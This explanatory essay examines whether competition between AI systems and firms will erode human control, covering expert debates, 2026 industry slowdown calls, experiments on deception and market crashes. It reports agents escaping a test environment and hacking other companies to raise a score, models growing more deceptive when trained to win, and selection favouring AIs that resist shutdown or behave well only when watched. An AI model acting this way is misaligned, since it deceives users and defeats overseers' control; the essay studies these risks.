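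Another commenter suggested that the difference was how hard the check-ins would be. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the AI would start out only slightly misaligned, and the pressure to skip the check-in would be most of the problem. If each one took a large share of the effort of training the AI, the AI's own misalignment would be more of the problem.

Shulman argued that governments would step in even if companies couldn't agree. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year, and China more than $14 trillion. Such powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of these powers that they were going to die along with everyone else. There would be few enough governments to bargain with each other, and they would be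 rich enough to accept a large cost and still stay ahead of smaller rivals.

This resembles the deal between four neighbours, which benefits them even if the other six never join. Shulman expected leaders to treat the danger more like nuclear war, which would kill them, than like climate change. He allowed that the argument might fail if AI let small firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them. He also thought that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, although they probably wouldn't.

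Critch was less confident. In that 2021 exchange, he estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a unipolar takeover of the world. These were personal judgements, and both were well below what he would have said three years earlier.

### Changes too small to bargain over

Critch argued that leaders might never face a moment that seemed to call for a bargain. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture within the first begins to care more about efficiency, and each change is too small for the leaders of either culture to call a meeting about it. The changes add up until the first culture threatens the second. By then the first culture's leaders can't suppress the subculture, and the second culture copies it to keep up, even though every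 AI has done what its own users asked.

Christiano asked why the subculture would win. People who care about human welfare can also invest and build, and he thought that keeping people safe and comfortable would take so few resources that those who did it would lose ground to competitors only very slowly.

A further problem with relying on small steps is that an honest adviser can add them up. A president can ask where things will be in twenty years if the trend continues, not just whether this month's automation is dangerous. So if advisers are faithful, something else must also go wrong for the danger to remain. The president might never ask, the adviser might be bad at forecasting, or the president might hear the warning and fail to reach a deal.

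One commenter described how bad forecasting could start a war. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that sincerely overrate their own skill. The systems persuade the leaders to make threats, which trigger a war too fast for people to stop. Shulman answered that an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should be able to forecast this risk. The commenter replied that leaders might trust an AI in war because it had done well at other things. This is a fair point, since a faithful AI can still be incompetent, and success in one field is weak evidence of skill in another.

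The failure to reach a deal seems to me the most likely of the three because it has precedents. Governments have had clear warnings about climate change for decades and have still cut emissions slowly. Better advice would help most where leaders disagree about the facts, and less where they agree about the danger but not about who should pay.

### Whom does an institution's AI serve?

Davidson argued in 2025 that convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. If AI did what its developers wanted, and settled conflicts between their wishes about as well as a fairly competent person would, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. People could have AIs invest for them, as venture capitalists do for clients today. They would stay rich, and their money would help them keep their influence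 over culture and politics.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time, however good their advisers were. He added that people who live off their capital may starve if they lose it, while workers who lose their savings can still earn a wage. Another reader pointed out that AIs face at least the same legal barriers to investing as people do. If so, wealth would flow to the people allowed to invest, which is the second outcome Davidson described.

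David Krueger, another co-author, thought that "relying on misalignment" was a very weak condition, because current systems are not aligned. He also suggested that powerful people might knowingly give up control, for example by accepting a deal that brings them a hundred years of wealth and then leaves everything to an AI. The more people take such deals, the harder it becomes for others to keep up without one. Leaders who would rather cooperate must still agree how to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously correct division.

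Kulveit rejected Davidson's claim more directly. He expects an institution's AI to serve the institution, and he thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves it more than controls it. His example is Britain's tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name although the king has little say over the taxes or how the government spends them. In the same way, people could own companies and hold high office while deciding very little.

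A reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones.

Kulveit also described a dilemma for governments. If American government AIs serve the state as a whole, officials may end up approving decisions they don't really control. If the AIs serve the president personally, the republic moves towards a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the AIs' goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

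Saying that every AI serves its own user doesn't settle who the user is. This is clear for a personal shopping agent, but a ministry's AI could answer to the minister, the law or the public, and their demands will sometimes conflict. An obvious compromise is an AI that obeys elected leaders within laws that a parliament can change, though this protects people only while they can still influence parliament. Kulveit and colleagues expect that influence to weaken once governments no longer need people's work or taxes.

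Davidson's second outcome also falls short of "benign" in the human sense. If a few people own nearly all the AIs, every AI can be perfectly faithful while everyone else loses control. Faithful AI would make it less likely that machines end up in charge, but it does not determine how many people share control.

### Can rivals who see a danger slow down together?

In 2026, companies competing to build the most capable AI began calling for slower development. This partly tests Shulman's argument, though people rather than AI advisers raised the alarm. In June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), Anthropic proposed a global agreement to pause or slow development of new frontier models.

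In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident led the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week after that disclosure, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. The signatories described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,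 OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives.

Company leaders went further on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development, even if it reduced growth. At the start of December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day.

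Anthropic also slowed down on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. The company is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

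These events support Christiano and Shulman. Fierce rivals recognised a shared danger, said so publicly and asked governments to restrain them all. OpenAI's pause followed an alarming incident, but Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, so companies don't always wait for a disaster. Anthropic's decision also shows that competition leaves at least some room for restraint.

Critch's side can point out that Anthropic's delay of one training run was not a joint slowdown. No agreement made its rivals wait too, so Anthropic was in the position of the single neighbour who holds back. The staff statement also says that the world still lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. Companies give up less by asking for rules than by slowing down, and Hanson's point that high compliance costs favour large firms gives these companies a possible commercial reason to ask. TechRadar's *AI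 companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* was sceptical in September that anyone was willing to slow the race, though Anthropic's later delay partly answers this.

The warnings also concerned dangers that are fairly easy to recognise, such as escaped agents, stolen models and AI that improves faster than people can control it. Companies have an obvious interest in avoiding these. Critch's gradual shift might never produce an incident that forces anyone to pause, so success in avoiding the more recognisable dangers would be only modest evidence that the shift could be avoided too.

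Governments may not want a slowdown even when companies do. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports President Trump's warning that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. The neighbours' table shows why this objection is hard to answer with better information. When four users hold back, each of them gains 1 compared with no deal, but each user outside the deal gains 4. An honest adviser could explain this to a president, but a president who cared most about staying ahead would still refuse to sign unless China signed too.

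## Does competition favour the AI systems that serve people?

If rivals can't agree to slow down, a lot depends on which AI systems win. Firms that attract money can buy more computing power, train better models and take on more customers, while those that lose customers shrink or copy the winners. This selection happens without a planner and spreads whatever persuades people to pay, so the result depends on who is paying and what they can observe.

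Suppose two AI agents help people choose phone contracts. Agent A saves its user €10 a month and charges €3, which leaves the user €7 better off. Agent B steers users towards phone companies that pay it a commission. It saves its user only €7 but charges €1, which leaves the user €6 better off. A user who knew all these figures would choose A, but most users would see only the fees, and B's fee is lower.

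B also has two sets of customers, because the phone companies pay it too. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) call developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when an agent may serve their aims alongside its user's. They argue that these arrangements reduce users' control and leave them at a lasting information disadvantage.

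### Would users notice a worse agent?

Krier argues that when switching costs approach zero, "parasitic agents get quickly identified and abandoned". Easy switching explains why users would abandon such an agent, but not how they would identify it.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees without human intervention. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had $100 to spend. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants learned about this difference only at the end.

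| | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Deals per person | About two more |
| Fairness of deals (1 to 7, with 4 the fairest) | 4.05 against 4.06 |
| Run that people ranked higher, among those who had each model once | 17 chose Opus, 11 chose Haiku |

The median item sold for $12, so these price differences are large. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

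Baronchelli (2026) comments in *Who governs the swarm?* that people could see the deal they got but not the deal they might have got. This is true of ordinary users, but Anthropic showed the participants their results from all four runs before asking them to rank the runs. Even so, 11 of the 28 people who could compare Opus with Haiku preferred what Haiku had got them. They may have cared more about the items than the prices. The sample is also too small to settle the matter, since at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus to rule out chance by the usual standard. The survey therefore gives no good evidence that people can tell the difference between the models, though it doesn't prove that they can't.

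Individual users would struggle to tell which of two agents is better. Suppose the worse agent costs its user $2.50 more per deal, while the value of a deal varies by about $10 (an invented figure) for other reasons. A user would need roughly 130 deals with each agent to be fairly sure which was better. A consumer organisation that pooled the deals of a thousand users could find out in a day. Anthropic detected the gap by running the same market several times, which no shopper can do.

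So Krier's prediction seems much more plausible if somebody tests agents and publishes the results. He partly allows for this when he writes that people need to ensure that loyal agents outcompete disloyal ones, and he suggests oversight where market forces fall short. But a disloyal agent could be harder to detect than the Haiku agents, which were only weak, because it might behave well whenever it suspected a test. On the other hand, secret commissions leave payment records, and one leaked contract could damage a company more than years of slightly worse deals.

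### What happens to honesty when models train to win

A company can also train its AI directly on what customers choose. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with simulated customers and two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate, or story, GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who each compared two versions of the text and picked one. One method trained the models on the winning versions. A second method also trained them to predict what the simulated people had thought of each version.

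This second method had the following effects:

| Task and model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
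| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, a trained model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

El and Zou's results are less dramatic than their abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise is also only about four more false pitches out of 1,024, from 23 to 27. When the AI judge assessed the same task three times, its count for the untrained model varied by more than that, from 18 to 26. The social media result for Qwen is much harder to dismiss, because false posts rose from about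 17 to about 49.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education instead of life story. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased again. Disinformation in the election task didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training worked on humans too. This does not show that people reward lies, because fewer than 3% of the trained model's descriptions contained a false claim. Most of its advantage must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. A seller who removed the false claims could probably have kept nearly all of the extra sales. If that is typical, sellers would lose few sales by being honest, and a law against deceptive selling would not have to overcome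 much commercial pressure.

Honesty did worse when lying was the obvious way to win. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, such as consulting and retail jobs. A client chose between two bidders from their public statements alone and could not check what either could do. Agents based on six leading models of 2025 then reviewed a session and rewrote their strategies. When the agents had no instructions on whether they could deceive, their win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. They also lied more, although at least 84% of their sessions had already contained a falsehood.

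Ying and colleagues also told some agents to favour truthful strategies when they revised. Gemini won every contract this way, but this is weak evidence that honesty can compete, because the Gemini and Kimi agents with this guidance still said something deceptive in about 40% of their turns and made more false claims per session than agents with no guidance. Deceptive strategies also carried over better to unfamiliar contracts. In nine new scenarios, Qwen won all of its contracts with a deceptive strategy and 67% with a supposedly honest one.

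The bidders in this experiment never had to do the work they promised, and clients couldn't warn later clients about them. A builder who wins a contract by inventing qualifications usually has to do the work, and the client can then judge it. The result therefore applies best to purchases whose quality buyers can't judge even after buying, such as much financial advice.

Selection also works on models that already have dispositions. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested models on dilemmas in which honesty required greater and greater sacrifices, and found that they became more honest the longer they reasoned. A company that trained its models only for sales might erode this tendency, but the models would start out with it.

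### Hendrycks's evolutionary argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expected competition to select for much worse behaviour than exaggerated sales pitches. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, began with three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions without genes, because they differ from each other, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies copy the successful ones. Hendrycks concluded that AI systems will evolve, and quickly, since a new generation might take minutes instead of decades.

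He then argued that this evolution would favour selfishness, by which he meant behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent will tend to win, because it can do everything the first can and can also break the law when that helps. An AI that only appears useful can spread as well as one that is useful, and an AI that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to remove. As people hand over more decisions to stay competitive, they lose influence over what the next generation of AIs is like.

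The argument about weaker constraints has a gap, because extra options help an agent only if other people can't tell that it has them. A bank that knew an agent would cheat whenever it could do so safely would demand more collateral or refuse to deal with it. An agent that could prove it never broke the law might win more business because of that constraint. The outcome again depends on what customers can observe, and at present they have no reliable way to check an agent's constraints.

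One of Hendrycks's own examples suggests that selection can serve users. He describes how people abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer when it became slow and insecure, although Microsoft had made it hard to remove. Browsers evolved in ways users liked because users could see when a page failed to load.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI evolution looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild. The more that intelligent planners direct a process, the less it resembles ordinary natural selection. Wolves had to survive on their own, while dog breeders chose obedient, gentle animals. AI developers and customers also choose systems for traits they want, so even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish machines. Boudry still takes the evolutionary argument seriously. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette,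 2026), he calls natural selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it would work as well in computers as in living things.

Both sides thus agree that selection shapes AI systems but disagree about who does the selecting. Breeders succeeded because a dog that bites is easy to identify. They would have had more trouble with dogs that behaved well only when watched. Domestication also requires the breeder to stay in charge, and part of Hendrycks's worry is that competition will lead people to give up that role.

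### Two teams and the alignment tax

The alignment tax is the competitive disadvantage of keeping an AI system safe and faithful to people. It can come from extra testing, slower releases, staff who review decisions, and profitable actions the system refuses to take. Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, used a simple model to explain why he thinks this tax could be fatal.

Krueger considers two competing teams of humans and AIs. Each week, the teams decide whether their humans should stay in charge for another week, and the team with more power at the end of the week survives. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B ask for the same, provided that they are sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicts that team A will survive and that its humans will no longer be in charge.

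The argument correctly concludes that B can at best match A, since adding a condition can't increase the most power a team can get. But the model doesn't specify how far behind B falls, and a slightly weaker team dies only because the model's rules require it. Another participant in the discussion asked why both teams couldn't survive. If alignment works, B's AI can pursue power in the same way as A's while still letting people decide how to use what it gains. B would then have nearly a 50% chance of winning, even if the winner takes everything.

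The same participant calculated B's odds if alignment still needs work. Suppose B starts somewhere between three months behind A and three months ahead, with every position equally likely. B spends a month on safety, so it finishes first only if it started more than a month ahead, and the chance of that is one in three. If the safety work has a 50% chance of success, B has a one in six chance of winning with a faithful AI. In this model, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would leave B a 25% chance of finishing first.

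A chance of one in six is poor, but B's caution puts it at a disadvantage only once. The participant thought this was the real disagreement, because Krueger expects the disadvantage to continue. Krueger argues that even a faithful AI needs checking, that good checks are expensive, and that people who skip them and release the system anyway will win. He also imagined a faithful AI telling its owners that it could build a successor that would beat their rivals but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. The owners might accept once. If they accepted seven times, and each attempt was independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 48%.

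### How much would it cost to care about people?

In his 2021 exchange with Critch, Christiano estimated how little it would cost to care about people. He considered a case where most of the economy saves and reinvests 99% of its income, while one person saves 95% and spends the rest on things that humans value. By his estimate, this person's share of the economy would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

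The loss may be even smaller. If growth is proportional to the savings rate, and the economy grows by a factor of *G*, somebody who saves *s* while others save *S* keeps this fraction of their original share:

*G*^(*s*/*S* − 1) = 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

The person loses about 31% of their share but becomes almost 7,000 times richer. Christiano added that taxes usually move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

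Extra spending is only one kind of alignment tax, though. Anything that slows a firm's growth year after year, such as waiting for people to approve decisions, can matter much more, especially in a fast economy. A firm that grows by 9% a year while its rival grows by 10% will be half its rival's relative size after about 76 years. If the rates are 90% and 100%, this takes only about 13.5 years, although the slower firm is still growing at nine-tenths of its rival's rate. A delay that happens once doesn't build up in the same way:

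| Handicap | Size relative to the rival after 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| One-month delay, both grow 10% a year | 99% | 99% |
| Grows 9% while the rival grows 10% | 91% | 63% |
| One-month delay, both grow 100% a year | 94% | 94% |
| Grows 90% while the rival grows 100% | 60% | 8% |

Keeping people in charge of every step might be a much larger handicap than any of these. If a firm grew by 50% a year while its rival doubled every year, its size relative to the rival would halve in under two and a half years. Nobody has yet measured this handicap across a whole business.

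Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for keeping people alive and rich. Owners could let AIs run a firm at full speed and then spend a few per cent of the income on themselves or others. The argument is weaker for keeping people involved in decisions, since that may slow the firm. He would presumably reply that a faithful AI doesn't need constant approval. The savings calculation would then depend on alignment that people can trust.

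Timing also matters. A participant in the discussion with Krueger said that feeding everybody costs only about 1% of world output. Another answered that letting everyone live as comfortably as they do now would cost roughly as much as the entire economy now produces. That would fall to 1% of output if the economy grew a hundredfold, but until then the expense could be a heavy burden for any country whose rivals refused to pay it. Critch accepted that supporting people would be cheap in the long run, but feared that those who ignored human values would gain a decisive lead early on.

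A smaller share isn't necessarily a disaster for people who are still getting richer, but it becomes one if those growing faster can use their size to take what others own. Christiano thought competition of this kind would do harm mainly through war or a race for resources in space without secure property rights. People who fall behind lose influence even if their property is safe, and they could lose everything if it isn't.

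### Could honesty and cooperation win?

The arguments so far treat serving people mostly as a competitive disadvantage. Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, argued in a January 2026 essay written with Claude Opus 4.5 that many of the values people fear losing are also "load-bearing", because they help groups cooperate and compete. Groups whose members can trust one another make deals that distrustful groups can't. They spend less on guards and lawyers, and they can pay together for things that no member would buy alone, such as defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. If these advantages are large enough, she argued, competition will favour honesty, respect and integrity.

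Suppose honest partners each gain €5 from every deal, while a cheat takes €20 once and then finds that nobody will deal with it. Cheating pays only if the cheat would otherwise have made fewer than four deals, including the current one. Two AI firms that trade thousands of times a day would therefore have a strong reason to be honest with each other. But this deterrent fails if a cheat can return under a new name, as the fraudster in Karten and colleagues' used-car market did whenever its reputation fell too far.

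Ammann wants people to build the tools that cooperation would need, including ways to prove that a party will keep its promises. She also describes two cases in which the argument fails. If attacking takes far fewer resources than defending, a cooperative group may have to use everything it has to survive, leaving nothing for the things that made it worth joining. If one actor becomes strong enough to defeat everyone else together, it has no need to cooperate. She guesses that defence has the advantage, partly because fighting over Earth would waste time that an actor could spend expanding elsewhere. One reader doubted this, pointing out that algae grow into contested water as well as the open water nearby.

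She is less worried about inequality if everyone's wealth is growing quickly. If Alice starts with twice as much as Bob and both double their wealth each year, Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. This is the same as the one-off delay in the table, and it is reassuring as long as both grow at the same rate.

The essay makes a good case that competition doesn't automatically destroy good values, but it is less clear that the winning coalition would include ordinary people. Partners stay honest with those they hope to deal with again, and a group of automated firms might be honest with each other while having nothing to gain from people who can't offer them work, money or protection. Ammann suggests that powerful AIs might still treat weaker parties well, because doing so would take few resources and would show other AIs that they make reliable partners. Human governments have sometimes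 cared about their reputations in this way, but not consistently enough for people to depend on it.

### When people do less of the buying

Selection by customers protects people because people are the customers. Suppose avoiding residential streets at night costs a haulier 2% of its revenue and wins it 10% more business from human customers, but none from automated firms. If *h* is the share of spending that comes from human customers, the policy pays when 0.10*h* > 0.02, or when *h* is above 20%. At 70%, hauliers with the policy earn more than the others and spread. At 10%, the policy loses them money and they disappear, even though human customers prefer them just as strongly.

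People may lose influence over what competition rewards well before they stop supplying the money. If personal agents choose what to buy, sellers will try to please the agents. El and Zou note that simulated customers would then be the real customers rather than stand-ins for them. Baronchelli reports an experiment in which AI models chose between similar products and papers, and showed a stronger preference than human judges for those described by an AI. A small shop that wrote its own descriptions could therefore lose sales even if its goods were just as good. Anthropic warns that competing for the attention of AI agents might not make people better off, just as competing for human attention often hasn't.

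If wages fall as well, more of the spending will come from people who own capital, and competition will favour AI systems that serve them. A company that sells yachts to a thousand investors, for example, has little reason to make its AI useful to anyone else, even if those investors' tastes are harmless.

In Christiano's example of an economy that saves 99% of its income, only 1% of spending goes on things that people consume. Almost all the rest pays for factories, computers and power stations, and automated firms would probably do most of that buying, so human customers would have very little influence over which AI systems spread. People would have to rely on their rights as owners, which would let them replace a manager or demand a dividend even if they bought nothing. Owners also have trouble observing what they pay for, because they can see a firm's profits more easily than how it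 made them. Anyone without shares would have to depend on a vote, a legal claim or somebody else's generosity.

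## Can correction keep up with agents that act at machine speed?

Votes, lawsuits and shareholders' rights all take time to use, and AI agents can do a lot in the meantime. Hayek thought goods keep flowing because somebody steps in as soon as a supplier fails. This works well for bread, since a baker whose miller fails to deliver on Monday can usually find another by Tuesday. If AI agents act thousands of times faster than people, people may step in only after most of the damage is done.

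### How much harm an error does before someone stops it

The harm depends on three things:

exposure = actions per second × seconds until someone intervenes × loss per action

Suppose a shop clerk misunderstands the rules and wrongly refunds €30 every three minutes. If the manager notices after two hours, the shop has lost €1,200. An AI agent that made the same mistake ten times a second would lose €2.16 million in those two hours. Somebody would have to stop it within four seconds to keep the loss to €1,200.

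The shop could slow the agent down, watch it more closely or cap each refund. But limits on each agent do little if the number of agents keeps growing. Mohammadi (2026) simulated a company with fifty purchasing agents in *The Irreversibility Budget*. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per order and had a limit on how often it could order. The company was willing to risk losing $250,000 in total. A warning about rising prices gave every agent a reason to buy at once. For 50 ticks of the simulation's clock, each agent had a 5% chance per tick of placing an order.

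The formula predicts the result fairly well. Fifty agents each place about 2.5 orders per tick, or 125 in all, and the company can't recover about $4,000 of a typical order. That puts the predicted loss at $500,000, twice the limit. In the simulation, which also included routine orders, losses averaged 2.4 times the limit even though every order followed the rules. With a thousand agents, losses reached 48 times the limit.

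*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts a formula that banks use for bad loans. It estimates the losses from a single agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the harm can spread. The formula is less reliable when one agent's action can trigger another's, because adding up the agents' separate losses then gives the wrong total.

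### When late correction makes things worse

Someone who reacts late may be reacting to a problem that has already changed. In a shower with slow pipes, people turn the tap further and further because the water is still cold, and then it scalds them. A simple equation describes this:

*dx*/*dt* = −*k* *x*(*t* − *d*)

Here *x* is the deviation, such as how far a price is above its normal level, *k* is the strength of the correction, and *d* is the delay. The price falls now at a rate that depends on how high it was *d* minutes ago. If *k* is 0.5 per minute, the outcome depends on the delay like this:

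| Delay | *k* × *d* | What happens to the price |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.25 | It returns smoothly to normal |
| 2 minutes | 1 | It overshoots, then swings less and less until it settles |
| 4 minutes | 2 | It overshoots, and each swing is bigger than the last |

Overshooting begins when *k* × *d* exceeds 1/*e*, or about 0.37. The price returns to normal only if *k* × *d* is below π/2, or about 1.57. At π/2, the swings neither grow nor shrink. The steady swing *x* = sin(*ωt*) satisfies the equation if *ω* = *k* and *kd* = π/2, but not for any smaller value of *kd*. The delay is then a quarter of a cycle, so the correction is strongest just as the price reaches its normal level, and pushes the price past it.

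Faster agents can therefore destabilise a market even if they all push prices in the right direction. Suppose traders see prices one minute late and correct them with a strength of 0.2 per minute. Then *k* × *d* is 0.2, and the market is comfortably stable. If new agents respond ten times as strongly to prices that are also one minute old, *k* × *d* rises to 2 and the swings grow. For the same reason, a human overseer who can't avoid a delay should usually make gentle corrections.

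The model leaves out a lot. Real swings don't grow forever, because some traders run out of money and others see a bargain. An overseer who remembers earlier corrections can also allow for the delay. Most importantly, the model assumes that everyone pushes the price back towards normal. Agents that sell because a price is falling push it further away, and so do firms that keep undercutting each other, as some did in Agent Bazaar. When these agents act sooner, they make the problem worse.

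### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The main indices were already down more than 4% that day, according to the official summary that TraderPlanet reprints. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the rest of the account by two American financial regulators.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. So the program sold faster when other traders were busier, even if they were only passing contracts back and forth.

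High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell in fractions of a second. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, according to the regulators' findings in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The index fell another 1.7% in about the same time. By 2:45:28, traders were offering to buy less than 1% as many contracts as they had that morning.

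The exchange's software then automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders, but the exchange filled none of them. When trading resumed, the price stabilised, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

Some individual shares had larger price swings. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many came from small investors, some of whom had stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls far enough. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. The Dow Jones average fell nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

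Fast traders probably made the fall worse. Just before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders' trading pattern was the same as on the previous three days. These traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they would not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

Other observers credit fast traders with the quick rebound. Fast traders kept trading throughout, and automated traders who bought futures while selling shares absorbed much of the selling pressure. This explanation is plausible, but Kirilenko and colleagues didn't measure who brought prices back up, so the evidence that fast trading amplified the fall is stronger. The five-second pause is still encouraging, because a rule that people had written in advance gave buyers time to return when there was no time to confer.

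American exchanges have since introduced pauses for individual shares. Under the current system, Limit Up-Limit Down, the price of a large company's shares can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

### A $23 million book about flies

Automated errors can also grow large without great speed. In 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's lab looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Two sellers were each asking more than $1.7 million for a new copy. Eisen watched the prices rise for a week and explained the cause in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database reprints.

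One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other program set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's. Eisen suspected that this second seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if anyone ordered it. After both programs updated, each price was 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268 times what it had been.

The programs updated their prices once a day, so the prices doubled about every three days. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. The next day, the first seller cut its price to $106.23, and the other program followed with $134.97. At the earlier rate, a price takes about 51 days to climb from $134.97 to the peak. The sellers could have ended the spiral on any of those days by looking at the page, and a maximum price of $1,000 would have prevented most of it. Luckily for them,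 the mistake cost little because nobody was likely to pay millions for the book.

### Circuit breakers for AI agents

The exchange's five-second pause was a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops or slows activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. Wang and Saxena (2026) tested several such rules on simulated AI traders in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. They asked three language models how they would trade in different situations, then filled a market with agents that decided the same way. Each agent managed 300 shares for one investor.

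In one test, an attacker planted a fake headline about an investigation into the company. In another, a large sale by an outsider caused a 9.2% crash, about as deep as the one in 2010. These are the average results with 400 agents based on DeepSeek's V4 Flash:

| Protection | Deepest fall after the fake headline | Deepest fall in the outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
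| AI agents, no protection | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Loss limit for each agent | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The fake headline never triggered the exchange pause because the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price. The freeze worked much better because it responded to any unusually sharp fall within a minute, without waiting for a language model to decide.

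A loss limit protected the market when it stopped an agent from trading. But when the limit made agents sell their shares instead, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. The outside crash also got worse when agents decided every minute instead of every four, with the fall reaching 35.9%, but using the freeze and the loss limits together still kept it to 9.2%.

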